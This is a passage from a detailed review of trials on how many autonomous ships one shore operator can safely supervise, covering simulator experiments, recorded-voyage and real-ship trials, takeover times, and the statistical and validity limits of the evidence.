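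Because only one person was tested on each combination, the data also do not directly show how much people differ from one another under the same conditions. Researchers usually handle this by assuming that three or more factors have no combined effect and treating any such pattern as chance variation. That assumption may be wrong here, because the late reactions were concentrated in one combination of three factors.

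### A handover, then a takeover

Every participant did two tasks in the same order, first a handover and then a takeover. The collision task that Cheng and colleagues analysed matches the description of the takeover and went as follows:

1. The ferry, or all three, crossed the canal back and forth while the participant watched.
2. A boat approached one ferry. When it was 40 metres away, the ferry detected it and gradually slowed to a stop to let it pass.
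3. The stop left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which had just left its berth. The automation could avoid one boat but not two.
4. The participant had to switch the ferry to manual control and steer it clear with the joystick.

If the participant did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry. The researchers set the available time by moving the second boat's berth. At 5 knots, a boat covers about 50 metres in 20 seconds and about 155 metres in 60.

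In this second task, only half of the participants had to detect the problem unaided. The other half received a request to take control, which appeared in a yellow box in the main view and was also audible, unlike the silent alarms in the MUNIN and MARIN trials. Responding to such a request is a handover, although Cheng and colleagues call the task a takeover. The best evidence on whether operators can find a problem by themselves therefore comes from the 16 people who had no warning, presumably eight with one ferry and eight with three.

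### Late takeovers with one ferry and with three

Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as late if the participant did not take control within the available time. The table gives the percentage of participants who were late.

| | One ferry | Three ferries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, with warning | 0 | 25 |
| 20 seconds, no warning | 25 | 100 |
| 60 seconds, with warning | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds, no warning | 0 | 0 |

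If each cell contains four people, one of the 16 participants with a single ferry took over late (6 per cent), compared with five of the 16 with three ferries (31 per cent). The difference is large, but the samples are small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +50 percentage points, so extra ferries may make late takeovers much more common or hardly affect them.

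Takeover time in seconds gives a somewhat clearer result than classifying takeovers as late or in time, because it contains more information. Cheng and colleagues found that it differed significantly between one ferry and three (p = 0.035). If their analysis included all 32 sessions and only the separate effects of the five factors, that p-value corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.5. The true delay could therefore be very small or very large. They found no significant effect of ship count on four other measures. If ship count had no effect, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.035 or lower about 16 per cent of the time.

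The other four measures were whether participants noticed the danger, how close the boats were at takeover, whether participants had a strategy for avoiding them, and how much distance they kept afterwards. The analysis of steering left out ten sessions in which the ferry had collided before the participant took over, so the results do not establish that operators with three ferries take control later but steer just as well once they have it. If the least attentive of these operators were in the excluded sessions, leaving them out would make the group look better than it was.

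The figure of ten is also hard to reconcile with the table, where the percentages work out to only six late takeovers if the groups were equal. Cheng and colleagues' steering percentages fit 22 remaining sessions, which supports the count of ten. Perhaps the groups were unequal, or some of the ten collisions did not count as late takeovers. The table's percentages are therefore safer to use than the number of people they seem to represent.

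Traffic confounds all of these results, because an operator with three ferries also had at least six more boats to follow, any of which might have looked like a threat. Veitch and colleagues attributed the worse performance to supervising three vessels, but supervising a single ferry among fifteen boats might have caused some of the same delay. Testing that condition would have shown how much of the difference was due to traffic.

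### The effect of time and warnings

Available time had the largest effect on whether participants were late. None of those with 60 seconds were late, compared with 38 per cent of those with 20. Six per cent were late with a warning and 31 per cent without one. The number of ships had an equally large effect as the warning.

In this experiment, participants with three ferries and a warning were late as often as those with one ferry and no warning, about one in eight in both cases. Better alarms may well allow higher ship counts for hazards that the automation recognises, but the system cannot warn about a boat that its sensors have missed. The table's no-warning row applies to such a boat, and in that row every participant with three ferries and 20 seconds was late.

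That result probably comes from only four people. If the true rate of late takeovers under those conditions were 40 per cent, the chance of all four being late would be about 3 per cent. So the rate is probably high, but it could be well below 100 per cent.

The perfect score with 60 seconds is also limited evidence, because it probably includes only eight people with three ferries. Even if the true rate of late takeovers were 31 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance that all eight would react in time. The result is encouraging, but it cannot show that one operator can safely supervise three ferries when given 60 seconds to take over.

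Some participants took control in time but with a boat already very close. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were still outside the minimum safe distance of 15.4 metres, which a boat at 5 knots covers in about six seconds. By this standard, 69 per cent of takeovers were adequate when participants had 60 seconds to respond and 20 per cent when they had 20 seconds.

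The p-value for the effect of available time on takeover time was below 0.0001, much lower than for ship count or warnings (p = 0.007). This is not a good basis for ranking the three factors, because some of the difference in takeover times follows from the design. Participants with 60 seconds could wait 40 seconds and still avoid the collision, which was impossible for those with 20. A participant who took longer in the 60-second version may have been watching a boat that was still far away, so the share of late takeovers is a fairer comparison.

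### Gamers, navigators and boredom

Veitch and colleagues concluded that gamers and navigators both had useful skills for the job and that neither group outperformed the other. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, the p-value for the effect of skill on takeover time was 0.99, so the two groups' average times must have been almost identical. With only 16 people in each group, however, the true averages could still differ by about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction.

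The simulator may also have favoured the gamers, who were used to steering through a virtual world on a screen with a joystick, while the navigators were used to real ships. Participants had to get out of the way of one boat within a minute, with no radio calls to other vessels or bad weather to plan for. Years at sea might matter more in a job that included those. The result is not a good reason to stop requiring sea experience, but it suggests that experienced navigators also need training at the new workstation.

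In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Veitch and colleagues reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of ships and with decision support, "favoring gamers". The published abstract does not mention this finding. Findings about combined effects are the most likely to be false positives in an experiment of this design. The preprint and the published abstract agree on the direct effects of ship count, available time and decision support.

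Veitch and colleagues found that 30 minutes of monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, monitoring time had no significant effect on takeover time, but it was related to how well participants handled the ferry. Longer monitoring does not seem to have made their handling worse. Among participants with 20 seconds who took control before a collision, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes then kept a safe distance from both boats, compared with none of those who had monitored for 5 minutes. With 60 seconds, the shares were 33 per cent after 30 minutes of monitoring and 25 per cent after 5 minutes.

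One possible reason is that people who watched for longer also had more time to learn the traffic patterns and the screens. In that case, monitoring time is also confounded, because boredom and familiarity increased together. Operators who already know the canal well would get bored during a long quiet spell without benefiting from the practice. Cheng and colleagues still recommended giving operators suitable activities during quiet periods to keep them alert.

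### From a canal to a shipping route

The fixed order of the two tasks probably helped participants in the second. By then, they had dealt with one emergency, knew how to take control, and had good reason to expect another problem, whereas a working operator might see nothing go wrong for weeks. Because everyone had the same order, the practice should not have greatly distorted the comparison between one ferry and three, but it may have made takeovers faster overall. The fixed order also prevents a fair comparison between handovers and takeovers, since any difference could come from practice.

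The short sessions are a bigger problem for staffing decisions. Half an hour of monitoring can bore someone, but it cannot show how attention changes over an eight-hour shift or after months in which the automation has handled everything. The takeover task also gave each participant only one collision threat, and only the half who received no warning had to detect it unaided. Whether an operator appeared vigilant would therefore depend on which ferry they happened to be watching.

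The times are hard to apply to other ships because the ferries were small. A ferry at 3 knots moves at about walking pace and can stop in a short distance, whereas a 200-metre bulk carrier must start manoeuvring much earlier. On the open ocean, the operator would usually have more than a minute's warning of a collision, but would also need more time to understand the situation and wait for the ship to respond. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggested different time limits for other vessels and waterways. Their recommendation to give operators more than 20 seconds applies to a ferry in a canal, and 60 seconds is not a tested safety margin for a cargo ship.

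Cheng and colleagues listed several limits of the experiment. The simulated canal lacked the variety of boats and speeds that the real ferry would meet, and people might perform differently in a real environment than in a virtual one, depending on how real the simulator looks and feels. The researchers relied on interviews to establish whether participants had noticed the threat and had a strategy, and wanted more objective data. Each factor also had only two settings, while real conditions vary much more. The experiment therefore cannot show whether performance falls gradually from one ferry to three or drops as soon as there is a second ferry to watch.

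As at MARIN, operators did not face more staged incidents when they monitored more ships. The collision task put only one ferry in danger, so no operator had to choose between finishing a manoeuvre with one ferry and saving another.

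## Trials with recorded voyages and real ships, 2025 and 2026

The NTNU ferry experiment and the trials before it were simulated. Three later projects used recorded voyages or real ships. Researchers in Tokyo replayed four recorded voyages at once, a Norwegian company had a technician ashore supervise three working ships, and NTNU tested an emergency system on one vessel in a harbour and asked experts to imagine having ten. None of the three projects tested whether one person can keep several ships safe with nobody on board to help.

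### Four recorded voyages in Tokyo

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese grant-making body, funds MEGURI2040, a programme to bring autonomous ships into use. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026), a set of slides from the programme's safety seminar on 29 June, describes an experiment at Tokyo University of Marine Science and Technology. (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ships.) An experienced captain monitored four ships at once in six scenarios over two days. The captain had the voyage plans, navigation data, a chart, and sound from inside and outside each bridge. An eye tracker recorded where the captain looked, and other sensors recorded heart signals and body movement.

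The recordings probably come from the university's training ship, Shioji Maru. JSTRA's *MEGURI2040 に係る安全性評価 2024 年度成果報告書 概要版* (2025), the safety project's annual report, describes how the university linked the ship to its Tokyo campus by Starlink satellite and monitored traffic in Tokyo Bay and off Chiba from the shore.

An advantage of recorded voyages over a simulator is that the other vessels behave as real fishing boats and ferries do. But the captain could not change what happened. The ships' crews had presumably dealt with any danger at the time, so if the captain overlooked a crossing vessel in the replay, it would still pass safely. The slides list no staged incidents and no measure of whether the captain spotted hazards.

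Murai reported that gaze depended on how congested the waters were and that mental workload was "stable". Gaze should depend on congestion, since a ship in heavy traffic needs more attention than one in empty water. But ships in quieter waters therefore got less attention, and the slides don't show whether any of them went unwatched long enough to matter.

"Stable" may be too strong a word for the workload result. The Japanese version of the slides, *自動運航船の遠隔操船者の能力要件に関する検討*, calls the same measure "tension" and reports only that it had no notable features. A flat heart signal could mean that four ships are easy to monitor, that watching a recording is undemanding because nothing depends on it, or that the signal is too crude to detect the effort. Comparing one ship with four would have helped to separate these explanations, but the captain monitored four ships throughout.

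The slides don't include the number of participants or any numerical scores, and they mention only a "great Captain", which may mean a single person. TUMSAT's list of Murai's publications, *論文*, has no paper on the experiment, but its newest entry is from October 2024, so a later paper would be missing. So far, the experiment shows that researchers can measure a person's gaze and heart signals while that person watches four recorded voyages, but it provides hardly any evidence that one operator can safely monitor four ships.

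Murai set out to find what skills a shore operator needs. The resulting list includes deciding which ship to check first, knowing how monitoring causes fatigue, and understanding how out of date each instrument's reading is. Delays are a particular problem when one operator monitors several ships. If data arrive 30 seconds late, a ship at 10 knots is about 150 metres from where the screen shows it, and an operator with four ships may have to remember a different delay for each.

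Murai also concluded from the workload result that operators need experience of the ship and the waters. The result can't show that unless people without such experience did worse. JSTRA's report mentions replay experiments with both mariners and non-mariners, which might provide this comparison, but doesn't give their results.

### Why interruptions may be costly

JSTRA reported that, in the earlier monitoring of a real ship from the campus, operators predicted the movements of many vessels in parallel. They looked again or revised a prediction whenever something did not fit, instead of going once through the textbook sequence of noticing, predicting, deciding and acting.

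An operator with one ship can keep making predictions until the other vessels are clear. With four ships, the operator has to break off to check the next one, and the unfinished predictions go out of date. In *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究*, a separate Japanese simulator study of single-ship and multiple-ship monitoring, Maehata, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) found that the safety of an avoidance manoeuvre depended on reassessing the situation as it changed, as well as on the first decision. This gives some reason to worry about the interruptions, but their abstract does not report whether participants with several ships reassessed less often.

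JSTRA's report also covers an experiment on another training ship, in which researchers cut off the radar, the cameras or the electronic chart. Operators took about as long to plan an avoidance manoeuvre with the remaining sources as with all of them. This is encouraging, but planning time doesn't show whether the plans were equally good, and operators with fewer sources may have taken no longer because they had less information to consider.

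### What the Japanese plan asks of four ships

The number four probably comes from the MEGURI2040 programme, whose second phase used four different ships. Nippon Foundation's *Fleet Operation Center Completed to Provide Remote Navigation Support* announced that the new shore centre and a mobile one would support all four at the same time in tests from July 2025. This describes the capacity of the centres and does not mean that one person would watch all four ships.

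Kondo (2026) set out the study's assumptions in the first part of the same seminar presentation. A shore team could monitor three or four ships only if each was in the open sea with no other vessel within a certain distance, which the slide leaves blank. Murai's finding about congestion therefore seems to apply to waters where the plan would not allow four ships per team.

The plan also assigns two people to ships with nobody on the bridge. A "Level 1" operator monitors the ships and reports signs of danger, and a "Level 2" operator decides when and how to avoid other traffic. Two people for four ships is less ambitious than MUNIN's one operator for six, though that operator could also call on a captain and a supervisor.

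If one ship's automation can no longer handle the situation, the team keeps that ship and immediately hands the other three to different operators. This deals with the main weakness of one-to-many supervision, that nobody watches the other ships during an emergency. But if the receiving team already has four ships, it then has seven, including three it knows nothing about. To avoid this, the centre would need either a reserve team or teams that normally work below their limit, and both reduce the saving in staff.

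Operators may have time to hand over their other ships in an orderly way. Kato (2026), who presented the companion experiment with one simulated ship, described an alert that goes off when another vessel is due to pass too close within 12 minutes. That is far longer than the 20 or 60 seconds in NTNU's canal. Kato's 16 participants, all certified deck officers, worked in pairs and then rated the skills that shore operators need. They did not have to hand over any other ships, so the experiments presented at the seminar did not test the step on which the plan for four depends.

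### One, two and three ships in Norway

Massterly, a joint venture between the technology company Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, has supervised several real ships under way. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the company received approval to supervise one ship from shore in July 2025 and two ships per operator in October. It completed internal testing and began a trial with three ships in February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, the technician Kenneth Vestly supervised the container ship Yara Birkeland and the cargo vessels Marit and Therese, which belong to the grocery company ASKO.

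The project is called Chief-to-Shore because it moves the chief engineer's job ashore. Kongsberg Maritime (2024) explained in its magazine that the engineer would monitor and control systems on the three ships from a workstation. The people on the bridge were still responsible for avoiding other traffic. Vestly's shift therefore tested something different from the trials at MARIN and NTNU, where the operator had to notice a boat on a collision course.

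In a press release, Kongsberg Maritime called remote machinery support "a first natural step", because much of the engineering work on board is already automated. All three ships are also electric, so their machinery may be easier to supervise than the diesel engine of an old bulk carrier. Even if an engineer can manage three such ships, a navigator may not be able to.

The bridge crews were a second safeguard. MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore* reported before the tests that the master and navigator would stay on board throughout, in constant contact by radio and camera, until the system had full approval. They were still on board for the three-ship trial. Vestly said of the work that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work".

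A crew on board can hide a shore operator's mistakes. Suppose the operator misses one fault in ten and the crew, independently, also misses one in ten. Both would miss only one fault in a hundred, so the trial would look ten times as safe as the operator alone. Keeping a crew on board is the right way to run such a trial, but unless someone records who noticed each fault first, the safety record reflects the operator and crew together.

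Massterly has published its milestones without response times, missed alarms or workload scores. Even with those figures, the three stages would be hard to compare, because the operators gained months of experience between monitoring one ship and monitoring three. An operator who coped as well with three ships in February as with one the previous July might have improved enough to offset the extra work.

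The early shifts may also have been uneventful. If each ship needed unplanned help once per 1,000 hours, as MUNIN assumed, three ships would produce one request every 333 hours, or about one in 42 eight-hour shifts. Because the company supervises working ships, it can measure the actual rate. A year of alarm logs would be more useful than another account of how the first shift felt, because it would replace an assumption that planners have relied on since 2014.

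Progress has been slower than Kongsberg expected. In July 2024 its magazine predicted full approval for Chief-to-Shore by the end of that year, but approval for a single ship came only in July 2025. *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), the Advanced Maritime Technology Expo's programme for a conference session on 16 June 2026, lists the start of the three-ship trial as the latest milestone and mentions no approval for routine work with three ships. Neither account names the authority that approved the earlier steps.

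The design of the workstation is also still changing. Kongsberg Maritime planned an "aggregated view" that always shows all three ships, with a "high attention mode" for a ship that has a problem. According to Workboat365, the project is now working on simple dashboards and "traffic light" displays, which seem similar to the coloured flags that MUNIN tested in 2014. The high attention mode could help an engineer solve a problem faster, but it could also narrow the engineer's attention, which caused operators at Warnemünde and MARIN to lose track of other things. The aggregated view can prevent this only if the engineer keeps looking at it.

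### Ten imaginary ferries

NTNU's harbour trial concerned the time between an alarm and a person taking control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to keep a vessel safe during that time. It is meant for hazards that ordinary collision avoidance cannot interpret, such as a flag signalling divers in the water.

A fast monitor compares the camera image with what the vessel normally encounters and raises an alert if something looks unusual. Software then marks several short routes over open water on the image. An AI model that interprets images chooses one or has the vessel hold its position. The operator can override the choice at any time with a joystick.

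If the system works reliably, it could help one operator supervise more ships by turning some takeovers into handovers, which give the operator more time. In tests of the system on 40 harbour scenes, AI models that answered in under ten seconds understood the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. Ten seconds is acceptable if the operator has a minute, but it is half of the 20 seconds that operators had under the shorter time limit in the 2024 experiment.

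The live run used one vessel and confirmed that the whole chain worked, from the alert to the operator taking control. In an accompanying formative study, meant to improve the design of the operator's display, the researchers asked five experts to imagine being responsible for ten ferries. Christensen and colleagues stated that they had not tested one person supervising several vessels.

Asking people to imagine a fleet is a reasonable way to get useful comments on a display. An expert who pretends to have been busy elsewhere may notice that a message is too long, or that it is unclear which ferry sent it. But because the other nine ferries are imaginary, the expert does not have to choose which of them to watch, remember where they were, or worry that one is approaching a pier. Any alarm must concern the one vessel on the screen, and the expert has nothing to catch up on after dealing with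 it.

With ten real ferries, much of the work would come from these things. If each ferry had a ten-minute incident every two hours, the operator would need 50 minutes of every hour to deal with them, and during any incident there would be about a 53 per cent chance that another ferry also had one.

No second incident occurs when the fleet is imagined. The experts could be asked how they would cope with one, but people's answers to such questions seem to depend on what they have tried. At MARIN, the number of ships that participants thought safe varied with the number they had just watched.

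The researchers could get much closer to an operator's real workload by showing one real ferry and nine simulated ones on the same screens and letting problems occur on any of them. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions. Massterly's three-ship trial began after their paper, but without performance data it does not demonstrate this either.

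## How far the simulator results can be trusted

Evidence on the effect of ship count still comes almost entirely from simulators. Its value depends on whether the trials measured that effect correctly for the people who took part (internal validity) and whether the results hold in a working control centre (external validity). NTNU's ferry experiment has a problem with internal validity because the extra ferries always came with extra traffic, and a more realistic simulator would not have fixed that. Massterly's trial used real ships and crews, but without a published comparison it can't show how much harder the third ship made the job.

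### How many people a comparison needs

The 15-second difference in reaction time between monitoring one ship and monitoring six at MARIN could easily have been due to chance. Researchers can use that difference and the standard deviation within the groups, about 28 seconds, to calculate how many people a better trial would need.

Suppose the 15-second delay is real, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. (Statisticians call this chance the trial's power.) With separate groups for one ship and six, the number of people in each group is roughly

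n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. With σ = 28 and δ = 15, this gives

n = 2 × 7.84 × 3.48 ≈ 55

Each group would need 56 people, after a small correction because the researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from their data. Two groups would need 112 people, and a third group with three ships would bring the total to 168. MARIN had thirteen participants, and its chance of detecting a 15-second delay was only about one in ten. Detecting a delay half as long would take four times as many people in each group.

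A company planning a control centre may instead want evidence that monitoring six ships causes no serious delay. If it could tolerate a delay of 20 seconds and the true delay were zero, a study with about 31 people per group would have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a longer delay. If it could tolerate only 10 seconds, the study would need about 123 people per group.

Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects that pass a significance test, although having few participants does not in itself push an estimate up or down. With four people per group at MARIN, the gap between groups had to exceed 45 seconds to be significant, so a true gap of 15 seconds could have passed the test only if chance had tripled it. The delay with three ferries at NTNU only just reached significance, so the true delay is probably shorter than the estimate.

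Small groups also reveal little about the slowest operators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take back control from automated cars and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than average. These slow drivers matter most for safety because they are the most likely to run out of time. A group of four has about a 19 per cent chance of including anyone from the slowest 5 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a group of 56.

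### Testing the same people at several ship counts

A trial needs far fewer people if everyone works with both one ship and six. Someone who is generally slow will be slow in both conditions, so their slowness largely cancels out in the comparison. The total number of participants is then roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ) × (σ / δ)²

where ρ is the correlation between people's reaction times at the two ship counts. If ρ is 0.5, the trial needs about 30 people after the small-sample correction, compared with 112 in separate groups. If ρ is 0.8, it needs only 13. Even if ρ is zero, 57 people are enough, because each supplies two measurements. No participant at MARIN or NTNU worked with more than one ship count, so those experiments can't show which value is realistic.

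The disadvantage of testing the same people with one ship and with six is that they learn between sessions. Suppose that, without practice, they take 35 seconds to react with one ship and 50 with six, and that practice saves 10 seconds in the second session. Participants who start with one ship take 35 seconds and then 40, a difference of 5. Those who start with six take 50 seconds and then 25, a difference of 25. If half the participants follow each order, the average difference is 15 seconds, the same as it would be without practice.

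This method, called counterbalancing, fails if people learn more in one order than in the other. Someone who starts with six ships may learn to scan the screens quickly and be 20 seconds faster with one ship as a result, while someone who starts with one ship becomes only 10 seconds faster with six. The average difference between six ships and one is then 20 seconds instead of 15, and adding participants does not correct the error. More practice before the first session would reduce the problem. Researchers can also check for it by comparing only the first sessions, but that again requires large groups.

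With one, three and six ships, there are six possible orders, so 30 participants would allow five people in each.

The order of conditions can still distort results when only part of it is balanced. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 people drive through a set of traffic cones on a test track after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automated driving. Nine had the short automated drive first and eight had the long one first, which balanced the comparison between the two durations. But everyone had already driven through the cones manually, so practice could have improved their driving after automation and hidden some of automation's harm.

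### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same numbers as the real task. For example, operators who take 40 seconds to notice a drifting ship in the simulator would also take about 40 seconds at work. It has relative validity if a change has a similar effect in both places, or at least one in the same direction. *Beyond Basics* gives the example of drunk driving, where a simulator can have relative validity if alcohol affects driving in the same way as on the road, even if all the speeds are different.

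The finding that three ships are harder to supervise than one needs only relative validity to be useful. A rule allowing one operator to supervise three ships also needs some absolute validity, because the regulator has to know whether operators will react in time.

The National Academies' *Shiphandling Simulation* (1992) proposed a basic test for simulators used in designing waterways. If the pilot does the same thing in the simulator as on the real ship, the simulated ship should follow the same track as the real one. A simulator can pass this test and still mislead researchers about shore operators if people watch the screens more closely in an experiment than they would at work.

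*Comparative study of the Skjold-class bridge- and simulator navigation training* (2016) used eye-tracking glasses to compare a passage through Norwegian coastal waters with one in a bridge simulator. The training outcome was the same, but the simulator passage seemed to require more mental effort. If this also applies to shore control, workload scores from simulators may be too high. However, the navigators moved from a real bridge with windows to a simulated one, whereas a shore operator looks at screens in both a real control centre and a simulator.

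Driving simulators have been compared with real driving many more times, with mixed results. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy described an earlier review of 33 validation studies. Only six demonstrated absolute validity, although most found some relative validity. Six may be an overcount, because a small study can miss a real difference. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covered 44 direct comparisons. About half of the studies found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid.

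A simulator can also be valid for one measure and not for another. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* found that when there was no obstacle, drivers controlled their speed identically in a real car and a simulator but turned the steering wheel more in the simulator. Likewise, a control-centre simulator might give a quite accurate measure of how soon operators notice a problem but an inaccurate measure of how well they steer the ship afterwards.

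The evidence is mixed on whether people react faster or slower in a simulator. According to Liang and colleagues, 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers took 1.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.72 seconds across published studies. The manufacturers' drivers may have been expecting to take over, so the difference may not be due to the simulators. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, however, drivers responded to another car's changes of speed more slowly on the road than in the simulator.

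That experiment also shows how hard it can be to establish relative validity. In the simulator, reaction times increased with the dose of dronabinol, a form of the active substance in cannabis, but the increase was significant only at 20 milligrams. On the road, they increased at 10 milligrams but not at 20. The drug may have had the same effect in both places and the results differed by chance, or the simulator may not have accurately reproduced the drug's effect on real driving.

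An effect may also differ in size outside the simulator. Pipkorn and colleagues found less harm from automation on their test track than earlier studies had found in simulators. All the drivers took back control well before the cones, and nobody crashed. But the cones came into view five to seven seconds after the request to take over, so the researchers could not tell whether the realistic setting or the timing had helped.

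Groeger and Murphy tested 30 drivers in two simulators and on the road. The two simulators gave largely the same results, but drivers' performance in them had little connection with the errors an expert assessor recorded on the road. A control centre should therefore be cautious about using simulator scores to choose its best operators. Likewise, agreement between the simulators at MARIN and NTNU would not prove that either resembles a working centre.

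The lack of motion matters less in a shore-control simulator than in a driving simulator. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) warns that without the feeling of motion, drivers in a simulator may misjudge their speed and feel less urgency, but shore operators don't feel the ship move at work either. A simulator can also copy a control room's charts, cameras and alarms quite closely, so the more serious differences from real work are probably in how people use this equipment over months.

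### Frequent incidents and short sessions

An unrealistic feature of a trial can affect operators' overall performance, the difference in performance between those monitoring few ships and those monitoring many, or both. If it makes every operator ten seconds faster, the times are wrong, but the difference between monitoring one ship and six is still correct. If it helps only the operators monitoring one ship, that difference is wrong too.

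Participants at MARIN had three staged incidents in two hours. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. Of these, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, and they recalled an average of about 11 such calls in their careers. Officers on watch presumably deal with many other incidents without calling the master, but incidents were still far more frequent in the simulator than at sea.

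People who expect incidents will probably notice each one sooner, so frequent incidents make operators look more vigilant than they would be at work. How this affects the comparison between ship counts is unclear, because expecting trouble may help someone with six ships more or less than someone with one. Trials that stage the same number of incidents for every ship count also understate the extra work that a larger fleet would bring. MUNIN's bursts of simultaneous alarms may have had the opposite effect, making six ships look harder to monitor than they would be on an ordinary shift.

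Real centres may also have many more false alarms than the simulators. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on evidence from 44 maritime professionals, gathered through visits and interviews. On one hybrid ferry, the engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. An operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one than a simulator participant seeing a red light for the first time.

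The sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes in Ålesund and half an hour at MARIN. In *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023), six navigation postgraduates controlled a simulated container ship for four hours by day and four hours at night. Their sleepiness increased for about the first hour and a half of the day session and the first two hours of the night session, then levelled off, so a half-hour trial would have missed most of the increase.

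Participants also responded more slowly to a sound at night, taking an average of 536 milliseconds compared with 475 by day. A difference of 0.06 seconds is too small to matter to a ship, but participants were waiting for the sound. A tired operator might take much longer to notice something unexpected. The experiment may also have understated fatigue, since participants left the simulator every 25 minutes for tests in another room.

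Short sessions probably make operators look better than they would be over a whole watch. It is unknown whether such sessions exaggerate or understate the effect of ship count. After two hours, an operator may become bored with one ship or exhausted by six. Li and colleagues' participants controlled only one ship and had something to deal with every half hour, so their results can't settle this.

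### New operators and unfinished screens

The simulator results probably understate how well experienced operators would perform. At MARIN, participants had only 20 minutes of practice at a job that nobody had done before. Inexperience may also exaggerate the effect of ship count, because only operators with several ships have to learn to switch between them. With a few months of practice, the difference between monitoring one ship and three could shrink considerably.

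But experience can also make people less careful. Unlike the wary participants at MARIN, someone who has seen the automation avoid many fishing boats may stop checking that it does. The early trials probably underestimate operators' skill and overestimate their vigilance, and nobody has measured which matters more.

An unfinished interface probably also makes operators perform worse than they would with a finished one, especially when they monitor several ships, as the control window did at MARIN. This is the best reason to think that later workstations will let one operator monitor more ships than the prototypes did.

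Real workstations are not necessarily tidier, though. Man and Persson visited a centre where each operator had up to 13 screens, and where systems had different controls and inconsistent alarms. During one visit, the connection to a ship failed. A prototype built for one experiment may be simpler and more reliable than a workplace that combines several suppliers' equipment, so the direction of this bias depends on what the company installs.

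### No danger and nobody to call

Simulated accidents harm no one, so participants might take more risks or pay less attention, but they may also think more clearly than they would in a real emergency. Some will try especially hard because researchers are watching. The direction of this bias is unknown and may well differ between people.

Operators probably perform worse in the simulator than they would in a working centre, because they have no colleagues to call on. In a working centre, someone else can watch the other ships while the operator deals with an emergency. Man and Persson found a centre that already did this, where a backup operator took over monitoring the fleet. The people they interviewed thought the arrangement might not work well with a larger fleet. A storm could create problems on several ships at once, and the backup operator might already be busy.

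A colleague can also explain a problem better than an alarm can. Wróbel and colleagues asked masters about their most stressful call to the bridge. The masters considered the officer's handover effective in 27 of 37 cases and the bridge's alarms effective in 18. They were judging from memory, but their answers suggest that an operator will understand the situation sooner when taking over a ship from another person than from the automation.

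The masters estimated that they needed about three minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. A shore colleague sitting nearby would not have to walk there but would still need the situation explained. Such a backup could let one operator safely monitor more ships on the open ocean, but could come too late for a ferry 20 seconds from a collision. A trial that includes a backup operator measures what two people can do, so its result should not be used to limit how many ships one person may monitor alone.

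The Warnemünde trial did give the operator colleagues, but its supervisor had only one operator to oversee, so its results were probably biased in the opposite direction.

### What a simulator can do that ships cannot

Despite these problems, replacing simulators with trials at sea would be very difficult. Under MUNIN's assumption of one unplanned request for help per 1,000 ship-hours, collecting 112 incidents would take 112,000 hours, or nearly 13 years of continuous sailing by one ship. In a simulator, 112 half-hour sessions take 56 hours. The incidents at sea would also all be different, and researchers could not ethically let a ferry approach a collision to see whether anyone noticed.

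A simulator can repeat the same dangerous situation for every participant and change only the number of ships. In *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks*, Brandsæter and Osen (2023) proposed using training simulators for controlled, repeated experiments of this kind. A new trial could therefore avoid the confounds and small participant groups of earlier trials.

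Simulators can also test whether operators intervene when the automation makes a mistake and leave it alone otherwise. Norwegian researchers developed a method for scoring this. In the experiment, the automation warns the operator of a possible conflict and shows how it plans to avoid the other ships. The operator has one to two minutes before the manoeuvre begins. Several experts judge separately whether an intervention is necessary, and the researchers drop any scenario on which the experts disagree.

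Each run then has one of four results. The operator may intervene in time when necessary, fail to do so, intervene unnecessarily, or correctly leave the ship alone. The method turns these into two scores:

sensitivity = timely interventions when needed / all runs where one was needed

specificity = runs correctly left alone / all runs where no intervention was needed

An operator who always takes control immediately would look excellent if only reaction time were measured. That operator would have perfect sensitivity but a specificity of zero, so both scores are necessary.

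Madsen and colleagues tested seven senior deck-officer students with at least two years at sea. Each student went through eight scenarios based on real traffic around a Norwegian ferry crossing, for a total of 56 runs. Intervening was the correct response in four of the scenarios. One student intervened in only two scenarios. Another intervened in seven, including all four that required it, which gives a sensitivity of 100 per cent but a specificity of only 25 per cent.

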